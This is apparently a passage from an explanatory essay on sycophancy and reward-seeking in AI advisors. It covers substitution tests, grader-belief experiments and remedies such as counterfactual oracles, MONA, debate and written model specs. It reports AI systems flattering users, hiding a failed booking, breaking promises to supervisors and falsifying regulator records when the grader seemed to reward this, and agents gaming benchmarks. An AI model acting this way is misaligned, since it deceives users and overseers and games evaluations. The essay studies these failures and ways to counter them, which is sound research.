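The engineer asked for advice in order to find out about pumps, so flattering advice should be compared with good advice. A well-argued recommendation of S would have had an expected outcome of 8.0, while flattering advice has an expected outcome of −5.7, a loss of 13.7. The loss looks much smaller if flattering advice is compared with no advice. Suppose the engineer, left alone, would have bought from N 85% of the time and otherwise bought nothing. The expected outcome would have been 0.85 × (−6) = −5.1, only 0.6 better than with flattering advice. The engineer's own wishes may still drive the purchase,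 but the view that a sycophantic advisor mostly wastes the engineer's time greatly understates the loss.

The view fits Prendergast's yes men and most of the experiments on agreement. It doesn't fit the booking assistant that hid a failed booking, or the same assistant after filtering, when it talked people out of their trips. Those users wanted to travel, and the answers that earned approval worked against that. The view also doesn't cover an engineer with no favourite supplier, who has no earlier opinion for the advisor to repeat.

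The three views therefore suit different cases. If the engineer understands pumps, the tool view is mostly accurate. If the engineer has a firm but mistaken opinion, the advisor mainly repeats it back. If the engineer has neither knowledge nor an opinion, the advisor effectively makes most of the decisions, and those decisions depend on what convinces people. A developer can find out which case applies by varying the operator and seeing whether the advice changes.

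### Changing only the favourite supplier

A substitution test changes only what the engineer seems to want to hear. In every version, the tester gives the advisor the same specifications, prices and failure records, and the same request for pumps that will run for five years. The engineer calls N the obvious choice in one version, calls S the obvious choice in another, and expresses no preference in a third. The evidence favours S in all three.

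| Engineer's favourite | Advisor that follows the evidence | Advisor that follows the engineer | Advisor that always prefers N |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | S | N | N |
| None | S | S | N |
| S | S | S | N |

If the recommendation changes with the engineer's favourite, the advisor is putting the engineer's likely reaction ahead of the request on this question. The table also shows that when the engineer favours N, an advisor that panders gives the same answer as one that has misjudged N, so the other two versions are needed to tell them apart.

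Real advisors don't give the same answer every time, so the tester has to compare rates. Suppose the advisor recommends N in 70 of 100 conversations when the engineer favours N and in 20 of 100 when the engineer favours S. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

An honest advisor may also have a reason to change its answer, because an experienced engineer's preference is evidence about the pumps. Suppose the records alone make the advisor 80% confident that supplier S is better than supplier N, and engineers' favourites are right 70% of the time. If the engineer prefers N, the advisor's confidence in S should fall to 63%, so it should still recommend S. If it had started at 60%, its confidence should fall to 39%, and it should recommend N. The test is therefore fair only if the records are decisive or the engineer's preference is plainly irrelevant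 to quality, such as a liking for N's sales representative.

The preference can also reveal a wish the request left out. An engineer who has worked with N for ten years may value that relationship, and an advisor serves the engineer by considering it, so a careful tester would state the engineer's priorities in every version. Differences in tone don't count against the advisor either, since it can break the news about N gently to someone who likes N and still recommend S.

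If the engineer has no favourite to swap, the tester can instead vary what the engineer finds convincing. In one version the engineer admires long company histories and in another new technology, while the five-year requirement stays the same. If the recommended supplier changes with these tastes, the advisor is choosing pumps by how convincing it can make them sound to the engineer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran something close to a substitution test when they placed a user's profile before the question. A shift in the advisor's answers does not show where the habit came from, since some of it can predate any ratings. To attribute the shift to approval training, a developer would have to run the same test on the advisor before and after that training and find a larger shift afterward.

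### Error, bias and aim

We can learn little from bad pumps alone about what the composite system was pursuing. An advisor that misreads a table will sometimes recommend N and sometimes wrongly reject it, in no pattern that depends on the engineer. These errors make the result worse, but better data or a more capable model should help. If the errors consistently favor whatever the engineer likes, the result is systematically shifted, and a more capable model might not help because it could become better at working out what the engineer likes.

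An advisor has approval as a goal only if it would look for new ways to win approval when the usual ones stop working. Suppose a developer stops training an advisor that flatters people, then forbids it to praise the engineer and requires it to list both suppliers' failure records. If the advisor has only learned a habit of praise, it will give a plainer answer, and the records may lead the engineer to choose S. If its goal is approval, it might compare the suppliers on the few measures where N does well, or ask a question that makes delivery time seem more important than reliability.

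It matters that training has stopped, because continued training can make an advisor look as if it is pursuing a goal. The booking assistant was still being trained when it switched from false confirmations to discouraging travel. The training process may have produced the switch by trying many answers and reinforcing those that users liked. Someone who saw only the results could not tell whether this had happened or the assistant itself had kept pursuing a goal.

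A developer can find a biased habit by testing the advisor in situations like those where it learned the habit. An aim of winning approval is harder to find, because it can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before, and it can also produce good behaviour during a test if good behaviour wins approval there.

### Whether training creates a wish for approval

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described what such an aim could look like in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, using interviews and trial runs. Some candidates are saints, who truly want to help. Some are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term or follow the letter of their instructions, whatever happens later. Others are schemers, who have plans of their own. All three can do well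 in the interview, so the child can't tell from good performance which one to hire. Cotra defines sycophants by their motive, whereas the experiments on sycophancy measured behaviour.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) to the assumption that a trained system automatically wants its reward. Reward changes a model during training by strengthening whatever computation came before it. If agreeing with a confident engineer earns a thumbs-up, training strengthens the tendency to agree with confident engineers. This can happen without the model having any concept of a thumbs-up, and the habit would continue in conversations that nobody rates. On Turner's account, what a model ends up pursuing, if anything, is an open question that can't be settled by what the training signal is called.

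An advisor that flatters from habit and one that wants approval can give identical answers, so ordinary evidence of flattery fits both accounts. If something changes the advisor's beliefs about what earns approval, an advisor that flatters from habit should carry on as before, but one that wants approval should adapt.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on models trained for coding and other tasks. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. They didn't state the grader's preference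 in the question because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

The researchers made two copies of each model. In one experiment, the first copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. If the model favors what the grader rewards over what leadership wants, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second.

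Højmark and colleagues tried this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

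The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed greatly after it saw documents about a grader that values honesty, but hardly changed after documents about one that values finished work. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify records sent to a regulator.

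They also used choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to test whether a model follows the grader when nothing else is at stake. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, at four points in training and across 14 coding tests. On average, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

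The contrast between authorities addresses the same difficulty as the substitution test. Højmark and colleagues first taught models about only one authority at a time, and the models inferred that the others must agree with it. A model could then follow the grader to please the user, much as an honest advisor might treat the engineer's preference as evidence about the pumps. Putting the grader and the user in conflict rules out that explanation.

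To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom a version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They give plausible reasons, including that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Still, the method did worst at measuring the desire to please users, which is the motive of the three that most resembles seeking an operator's approval.

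The results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's objection, that models never learn to aim at reward. At least one large training run produced a model that adjusted its behaviour to its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations related to graders, and that suppressing them changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Turner's more careful claim, that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, is still consistent with these results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and found no such effect.

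The OLMo result comes from a small replication in a training course, using a model with a different training run from o3's, so it doesn't refute the finding about o3. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 came to agree more with users' opinions during the same kind of training. If both findings hold for the same version of the model, its agreement grew without any sign that it had begun to care about its grader. But the two tests are very different, since one is about opinions and the other about code.

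Applying the o3 results to advice requires extrapolation, because the grader in the documents was an automatic program that scores code. The models favoured it over users. If a chat advisor learned the same tendency, it would try to satisfy whoever or whatever scores its answers in training, which may not be the engineer asking for advice. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on simple rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. They limit their claims to the coding situations they tested and can't fully rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. These versions of o3 also had not gone through the safety training that commercial models receive.

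They also report that some models recognized a test when the conflict between grader and user appeared openly in the question. One chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. This is a problem for substitution tests, because an advisor that sought its evaluators' approval could recommend S to every version of the engineer in a test it recognized and still recommend N outside the test to an engineer who likes N.

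### Why an aim might spread during training

The argument behind Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem can apply to ways of thinking as well as kinds of answer. If reasoning about what evaluators will like tends to come before highly rated answers, training will make such reasoning more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea on features inside a model, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which occurs because answers with the trait earn more or less reward than others, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself as training alters the model. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three features. At the start, one was correlated with higher reward, one with lower reward and one with neither. When the researchers held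 the features' definitions fixed so that only selection could operate, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not reliably with the size. A feature that accompanies correct answers can spread in this way without helping to solve the problems.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about reward-seeking instead of relying on intuition. They checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

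Suppose a developer trains an advisor on 10,000 practice answers. If all of them are about pumps, a habit specific to pumps can improve on every answer. If they cover 100 subjects equally, each specialized habit can improve on only 100 answers, while a general habit of asking what the evaluator would like can still improve on all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which each attempt either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominate. However, the model assumes that such reasoning initially earns more reward than the specific skills do and transfers well between tasks, and neither is certain for a real advisor.

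Chat advisors answer questions on almost every subject, so their training has the variety that these arguments call for. But that variety would also favour other general strategies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Working out what is true and reporting it is also a general strategy, which works for questions about pumps, valves or medicine. It competes well with seeking approval only where evaluators can recognize a true answer.

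## Training signals that do not depend on the operator's reaction

Evaluators who can't tell which answers about pumps are true will sometimes reward the wrong ones, so researchers have looked for rewards that don't depend on the evaluator's judgment. One option is to have a program wait to see how long the pumps run, then compare the result with the advisor's answer. People still read the answer and act on it, however, so an advisor could improve its score by changing what happens instead of predicting it well.

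### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody sees, a design they call the counterfactual oracle. Suppose a trade association wants to know how many of N's pumps will break down nationwide this year. The question goes through four steps:

1. The oracle gives a number without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with a small chance of hiding it.
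3. If the answer stays visible, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the association read the number.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system counts the year's breakdowns and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true number and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula that gives the highest average score to a forecaster who reports its real expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the oracle expects 40 breakdowns, answering 10 lowers its expected score by 30² = 900. Adding flattery or a plea for release gains it nothing, because nobody is reading whenever it can earn a reward.

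A counterfactual oracle's forecasts become less accurate once people read them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5, but the oracle still predicts 6, the profit if nobody saw the forecast.

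*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* disputes that the design is safe, because training might produce a model that optimizes for something other than its score on the current hidden answer, such as its success on later questions. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that the scoring program is a physical system, which a capable enough oracle might find a way to influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their argument that the oracle can't do this.

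Another commenter points out that several organizations might run such oracles on the same market. If two of them each hide 1% of answers at random, both answers are hidden for only one question in 10,000. Each oracle therefore learns almost entirely from rounds in which people have read the other's prediction, and the two could learn to jointly manipulate the market through their predictions. Using the same random draw for both would avoid this, but the organizations would have to coordinate.

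### Recommendations that somebody has to follow

The number of breakdowns nationwide will become known whether or not anyone reads the forecast, but the result of buying from S will become known only if somebody buys from S. An engineer who can't see the oracle's recommendation of S might buy from N out of habit, leaving no result to score the recommendation against. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can likewise learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests it in the rounds when the answer is hidden. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than recommendations.

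Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can handle some recommendations. The oracle picks from a short list of permitted answers, so it can't add arguments or praise. For choosing a research project, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen one, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does.

The engineer could split the order between N and S in the same way. With the earlier values of −6 for N's pumps and +10 for S's, recommending S would earn 10 − (−6) = 16 and recommending N would earn −16. However, each comparison requires a split order, which is worth an average of 2 to the factory, compared with 10 for buying only from S. The reader also sees this oracle's answer, so the answer can still affect the result. For example, the maintenance team may look after the advisor's chosen pumps better if it knows which ones they are.

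### Forecasts that people act on

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which scoring forecasts for accuracy leads to a harmful decision. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20% and makes the forecast far too high. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected score because it doesn't trigger the care and is fairly close to the resulting 90% risk, but it also leads to the most deaths.

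If the unit asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, the forecaster may overstate the risk under extra care. The unit will then withhold that care, and nobody will find out that the forecast was wrong. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster will lead them to the best option.

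Hudson uses one of their examples, which also works for pumps. Suppose S's pumps have a 50% chance of running for five years and N's have a 25% chance. The advisor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports both chances honestly, the engineer buys from S, and the advisor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that S's chance is only 20%, the engineer buys N's worse pumps, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because it is easier to predict whether those pumps will last five years.

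Hudson solves this by having two advisors compete, with each one's score equal to its own accuracy minus the other's. The engineer reads all the forecasts from both and picks the supplier with the most favourable one. If both advisors understate S's chance as 20%, the engineer buys from N and both score 0. One of them can do better by giving the honest 50%. The engineer then buys from S, and the honest advisor expects to score 0.22 while the other loses the same amount. Exaggerating N's chance also fails, because the rival can forecast N honestly and score higher.

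An advisor no longer gains by steering the engineer toward a predictable supplier, because that makes both advisors' forecasts easier. Hudson proves that the operator picks the best option in any equilibrium of this contest, and that only zero-sum scoring can guarantee this. In an experiment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, a small network trained this way gave more accurate forecasts overall and led to better decisions. An ordinary network became more accurate about the chosen action by influencing the choice. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.

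The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which no advisor on pumps does. Forecasters in the contest also have only a weak reason to be honest about options the operator doesn't choose, unless the operator sometimes picks among the good options at random. Someone still has to wait five years for the pumps' results. The method has been tested only in this artificial setting, so we don't know how well it works for language models that give advice in words.

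### Approval of one step at a time

Many answers can't be scored against events in time, so some proposals still use human approval but limit what an advisor can gain by influencing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimate concerns the overseer as they are now, the agent gains nothing by changing them. For example, suppose an overseer named Bob would hate conspiracy theories until he had seen some, then become enthusiastic about them. The agent would use the low rating he would give them beforehand and ignore his later enthusiasm.

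*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

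In one MONA experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was rewarded for passing those tests. In the first step, the model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so almost any trivial program could pass. Under MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but much better on a separate set of thorough ones. The overseer didn't need to notice the trick, because the model got no reward in the first step for making the second step easier.

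MONA would remove the reward for lowering the engineer's standards in one conversation to get better ratings in the next nine. It would not stop flattery that wins a better rating straight away. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't fix sycophancy in individual answers, and that an agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe its action will turn out well. A far-sighted overseer could mark flattery down for damaging the engineer's trust, but only if the overseer recognises it.

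MONA also conflicts with basing approval on observed results, which is one way to correct short-sighted ratings. An advisor can then gain again by influencing those results, and Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step tricks could return. Ratings based on simulated hindsight are more compatible with MONA because they use predicted consequences instead of real ones. An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

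### An opponent for the advisor

Approval of a single answer depends on what the evaluator notices, so another approach is to help the evaluator notice more. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. If one system recommends N, the other has an incentive to bring up the breakdown records. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which resembles the engineer's ordinary situation because the judge hears a single expert argue for one answer.

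*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes an early result by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made their judgments less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human and AI judges, consultancy was less accurate than debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

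That condition matters because a real advisor is usually right more than half the time. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a weak consultant's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, but 90% of a strong consultant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If both consultants are right half the time, the strong one lowers the judge's accuracy from 65% to 55%. If both are right 90% of the time, the strong one raises accuracy from 81% to 83%. Consultancy experiments therefore show how dangerous a persuasive advisor is when it is wrong, but their advisors are wrong more often than real ones usually are.

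*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this trade-off when AI judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate. A consultant arguing for the right answer helped the judges more than debate did, but one arguing for the wrong answer misled them more. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o's judgments depended on whether the correct side spoke first.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Their most confident judgments after the debate were also more reliable. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not statistical evidence of a benefit. Weaker AI judges did not improve. This is a problem for training because developers need far more judgments than people can supply and would like an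 inexpensive model to make most of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests that use directly and gets a more favourable result. A weak judge scores a stronger model's answers either alone, with a consultant, or with a critic who looks for faults. The consultant doesn't have to defend a wrong answer, so the comparison is fairer than in earlier work. The result may be more favourable because the critic's job is closer to checking an answer than to arguing for a rival one. The paper also cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best among four oversight games, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

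A critic helps mainly by pointing out evidence the advisor omitted. The engineer no longer has to discover N's breakdowns alone, and the advisor gains less by leaving them out when a critic is likely to mention them. But the reward still goes to whatever convinces the judge. If the critic's objection requires a calculation about metal fatigue that the engineer can't follow, the advisor may still earn the reward with a smooth reply.

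### Different raters, and labels for the raters

A developer can also take ratings from someone other than the person who asked. An independent rater has no loyalty to supplier N, and the developer could remove the engineer's remark about N before showing the rater the answer. Comparison data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are consistent with some benefit, since recruited annotators favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much less than Chatbot Arena's voters did. But an independent rater may know no more about pumps than the engineer does. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also had no stake in the answers, and models trained with RLHF still misled them.

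If the developer knows how raters differ, it can give the model that information. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add to every training example a description of the evaluator, such as how easily the user can sway them. When people use the finished model, the developer gives it a description of an evaluator whom nobody can sway. The hope is that the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to a better evaluator than any described in training.

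One experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model marked it right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for marking it wrong and s for marking it right, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 with the evaluator's suggestibility. If s is evenly spread over that range, both responses earn the same on average, so the reward doesn't favor correcting the user when the model can't tell evaluators apart. A model given a label for the evaluator's suggestibility can learn to correct the user whenever s is below 1.

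| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

With correct labels, the model learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three, so the average combines two very different results. If the rate in those three runs stayed near the original model's 47.4%, the model agreed with wrong answers only about 9% of the time in the other six.

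About half the evaluators in this experiment already rewarded correction more than agreement, and the labels identified them. Developers rarely know that much about their raters. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased answers, the model gave even-handed ones 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training. The slants also ran in both directions, so the model could find a middle. If every rater overrates N for the same unknown reason, the developer cannot write an accurate label.

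### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want an advisor to behave, so that training doesn't depend entirely on what raters like. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models should not say what they think people want to hear.

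According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities, in cases they didn't anticipate. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, such as later regretting an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the engineer's case, the advisor should describe N's breakdowns plainly and leave the engineer free to buy from N anyway. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the related value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

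*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states Anthropic's intention that its assistant, Claude, should avoid flattery and should not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Similarly, an engineer might endorse relying on an advisor to choose bolts but not to choose a supplier.

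A principle affects training only after someone turns it into examples or scores. Developers can train a model to imitate answers that follow the principles, or have an AI judge compare answers against them. Anthropic's constitution states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Scoring answers on whether they follow the rules, instead of whether someone likes them, removes the reward for flattery if the judge can recognise it. The judge must still decide whether praise is flattery or a correct assessment. Badly written rules can make the problem worse, like the rule for social harmony that rewarded avoiding corrections.

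Little public evidence shows how much the principles themselves reduce sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a case where a model broke OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and, according to Constantin, is testing new training methods to teach its values. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The engineer who has worked happily with N for ten years would be a better example, because the advisor has to weigh a real preference against a bad product.

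### Benchmarks and automated researchers

A benchmark can replace the judge when the correct answers are known. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures, including sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 for this work. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

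The agents reduced all ten failures in the study but made the least progress on sycophancy. The best of 221 methods closed 26% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. At that rate, a model that stood by the truth 60% of the time on a test would improve to about 70%. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to a model twice the size.

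In Chen and colleagues' tests, sycophancy meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, so the tests need questions with known answers. Training on such questions can teach an advisor to resist pressure about arithmetic or history. The habit may carry over to advice about pumps, but Chen and colleagues did not test that. Other automatic rewards don't reliably reduce sycophancy, since OLMo 3 agreed more with users' opinions after training on verifiable rewards.

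Agents can also game benchmarks. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. An agent rewarded for its score has an incentive to raise it by any available means, just as an advisor rewarded for approval has an incentive to win approval by any available means.

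### Remedies and the errors they address

The table includes the remedies from earlier sections: hindsight simulation, the penalty on agreement, and the filter that led the booking assistant to talk people out of their trips.

| Remedy | What earns the reward | Error it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | Approval after predicted consequences | False hopes when rating | Wrong predictions, unnoticed omissions |
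| Penalties and filters | Approval, minus detected faults | Known kinds of bad answer | Faults the detector misses |
| Counterfactual oracle | Accuracy of hidden forecasts | Influence on readers | Advice that someone must follow to test |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Results compared with a random choice | Persuasive wording | Cost of trying the alternative |
| Joint scoring | Accuracy compared with a rival's | Steering toward predictable options | Forecasters who lack the facts |
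| MONA | Approval of the current step | Influence on later ratings | Flattery in a single answer |
| Debate and critics | Approval after hearing objections | Missing evidence | Judges who can't follow the argument |
| Independent raters | Approval from someone with no stake | Attachment to one's own opinion | Ignorance shared with the operator |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Approval, with the rater described | Known differences between raters | Biases nobody can label |
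| Written principles | Conformity with stated rules | Rewards for merely pleasing people | Mistakes in applying the rules |
| Benchmarks | Agreement with known answers | Giving in to false beliefs | Questions with no answer key |
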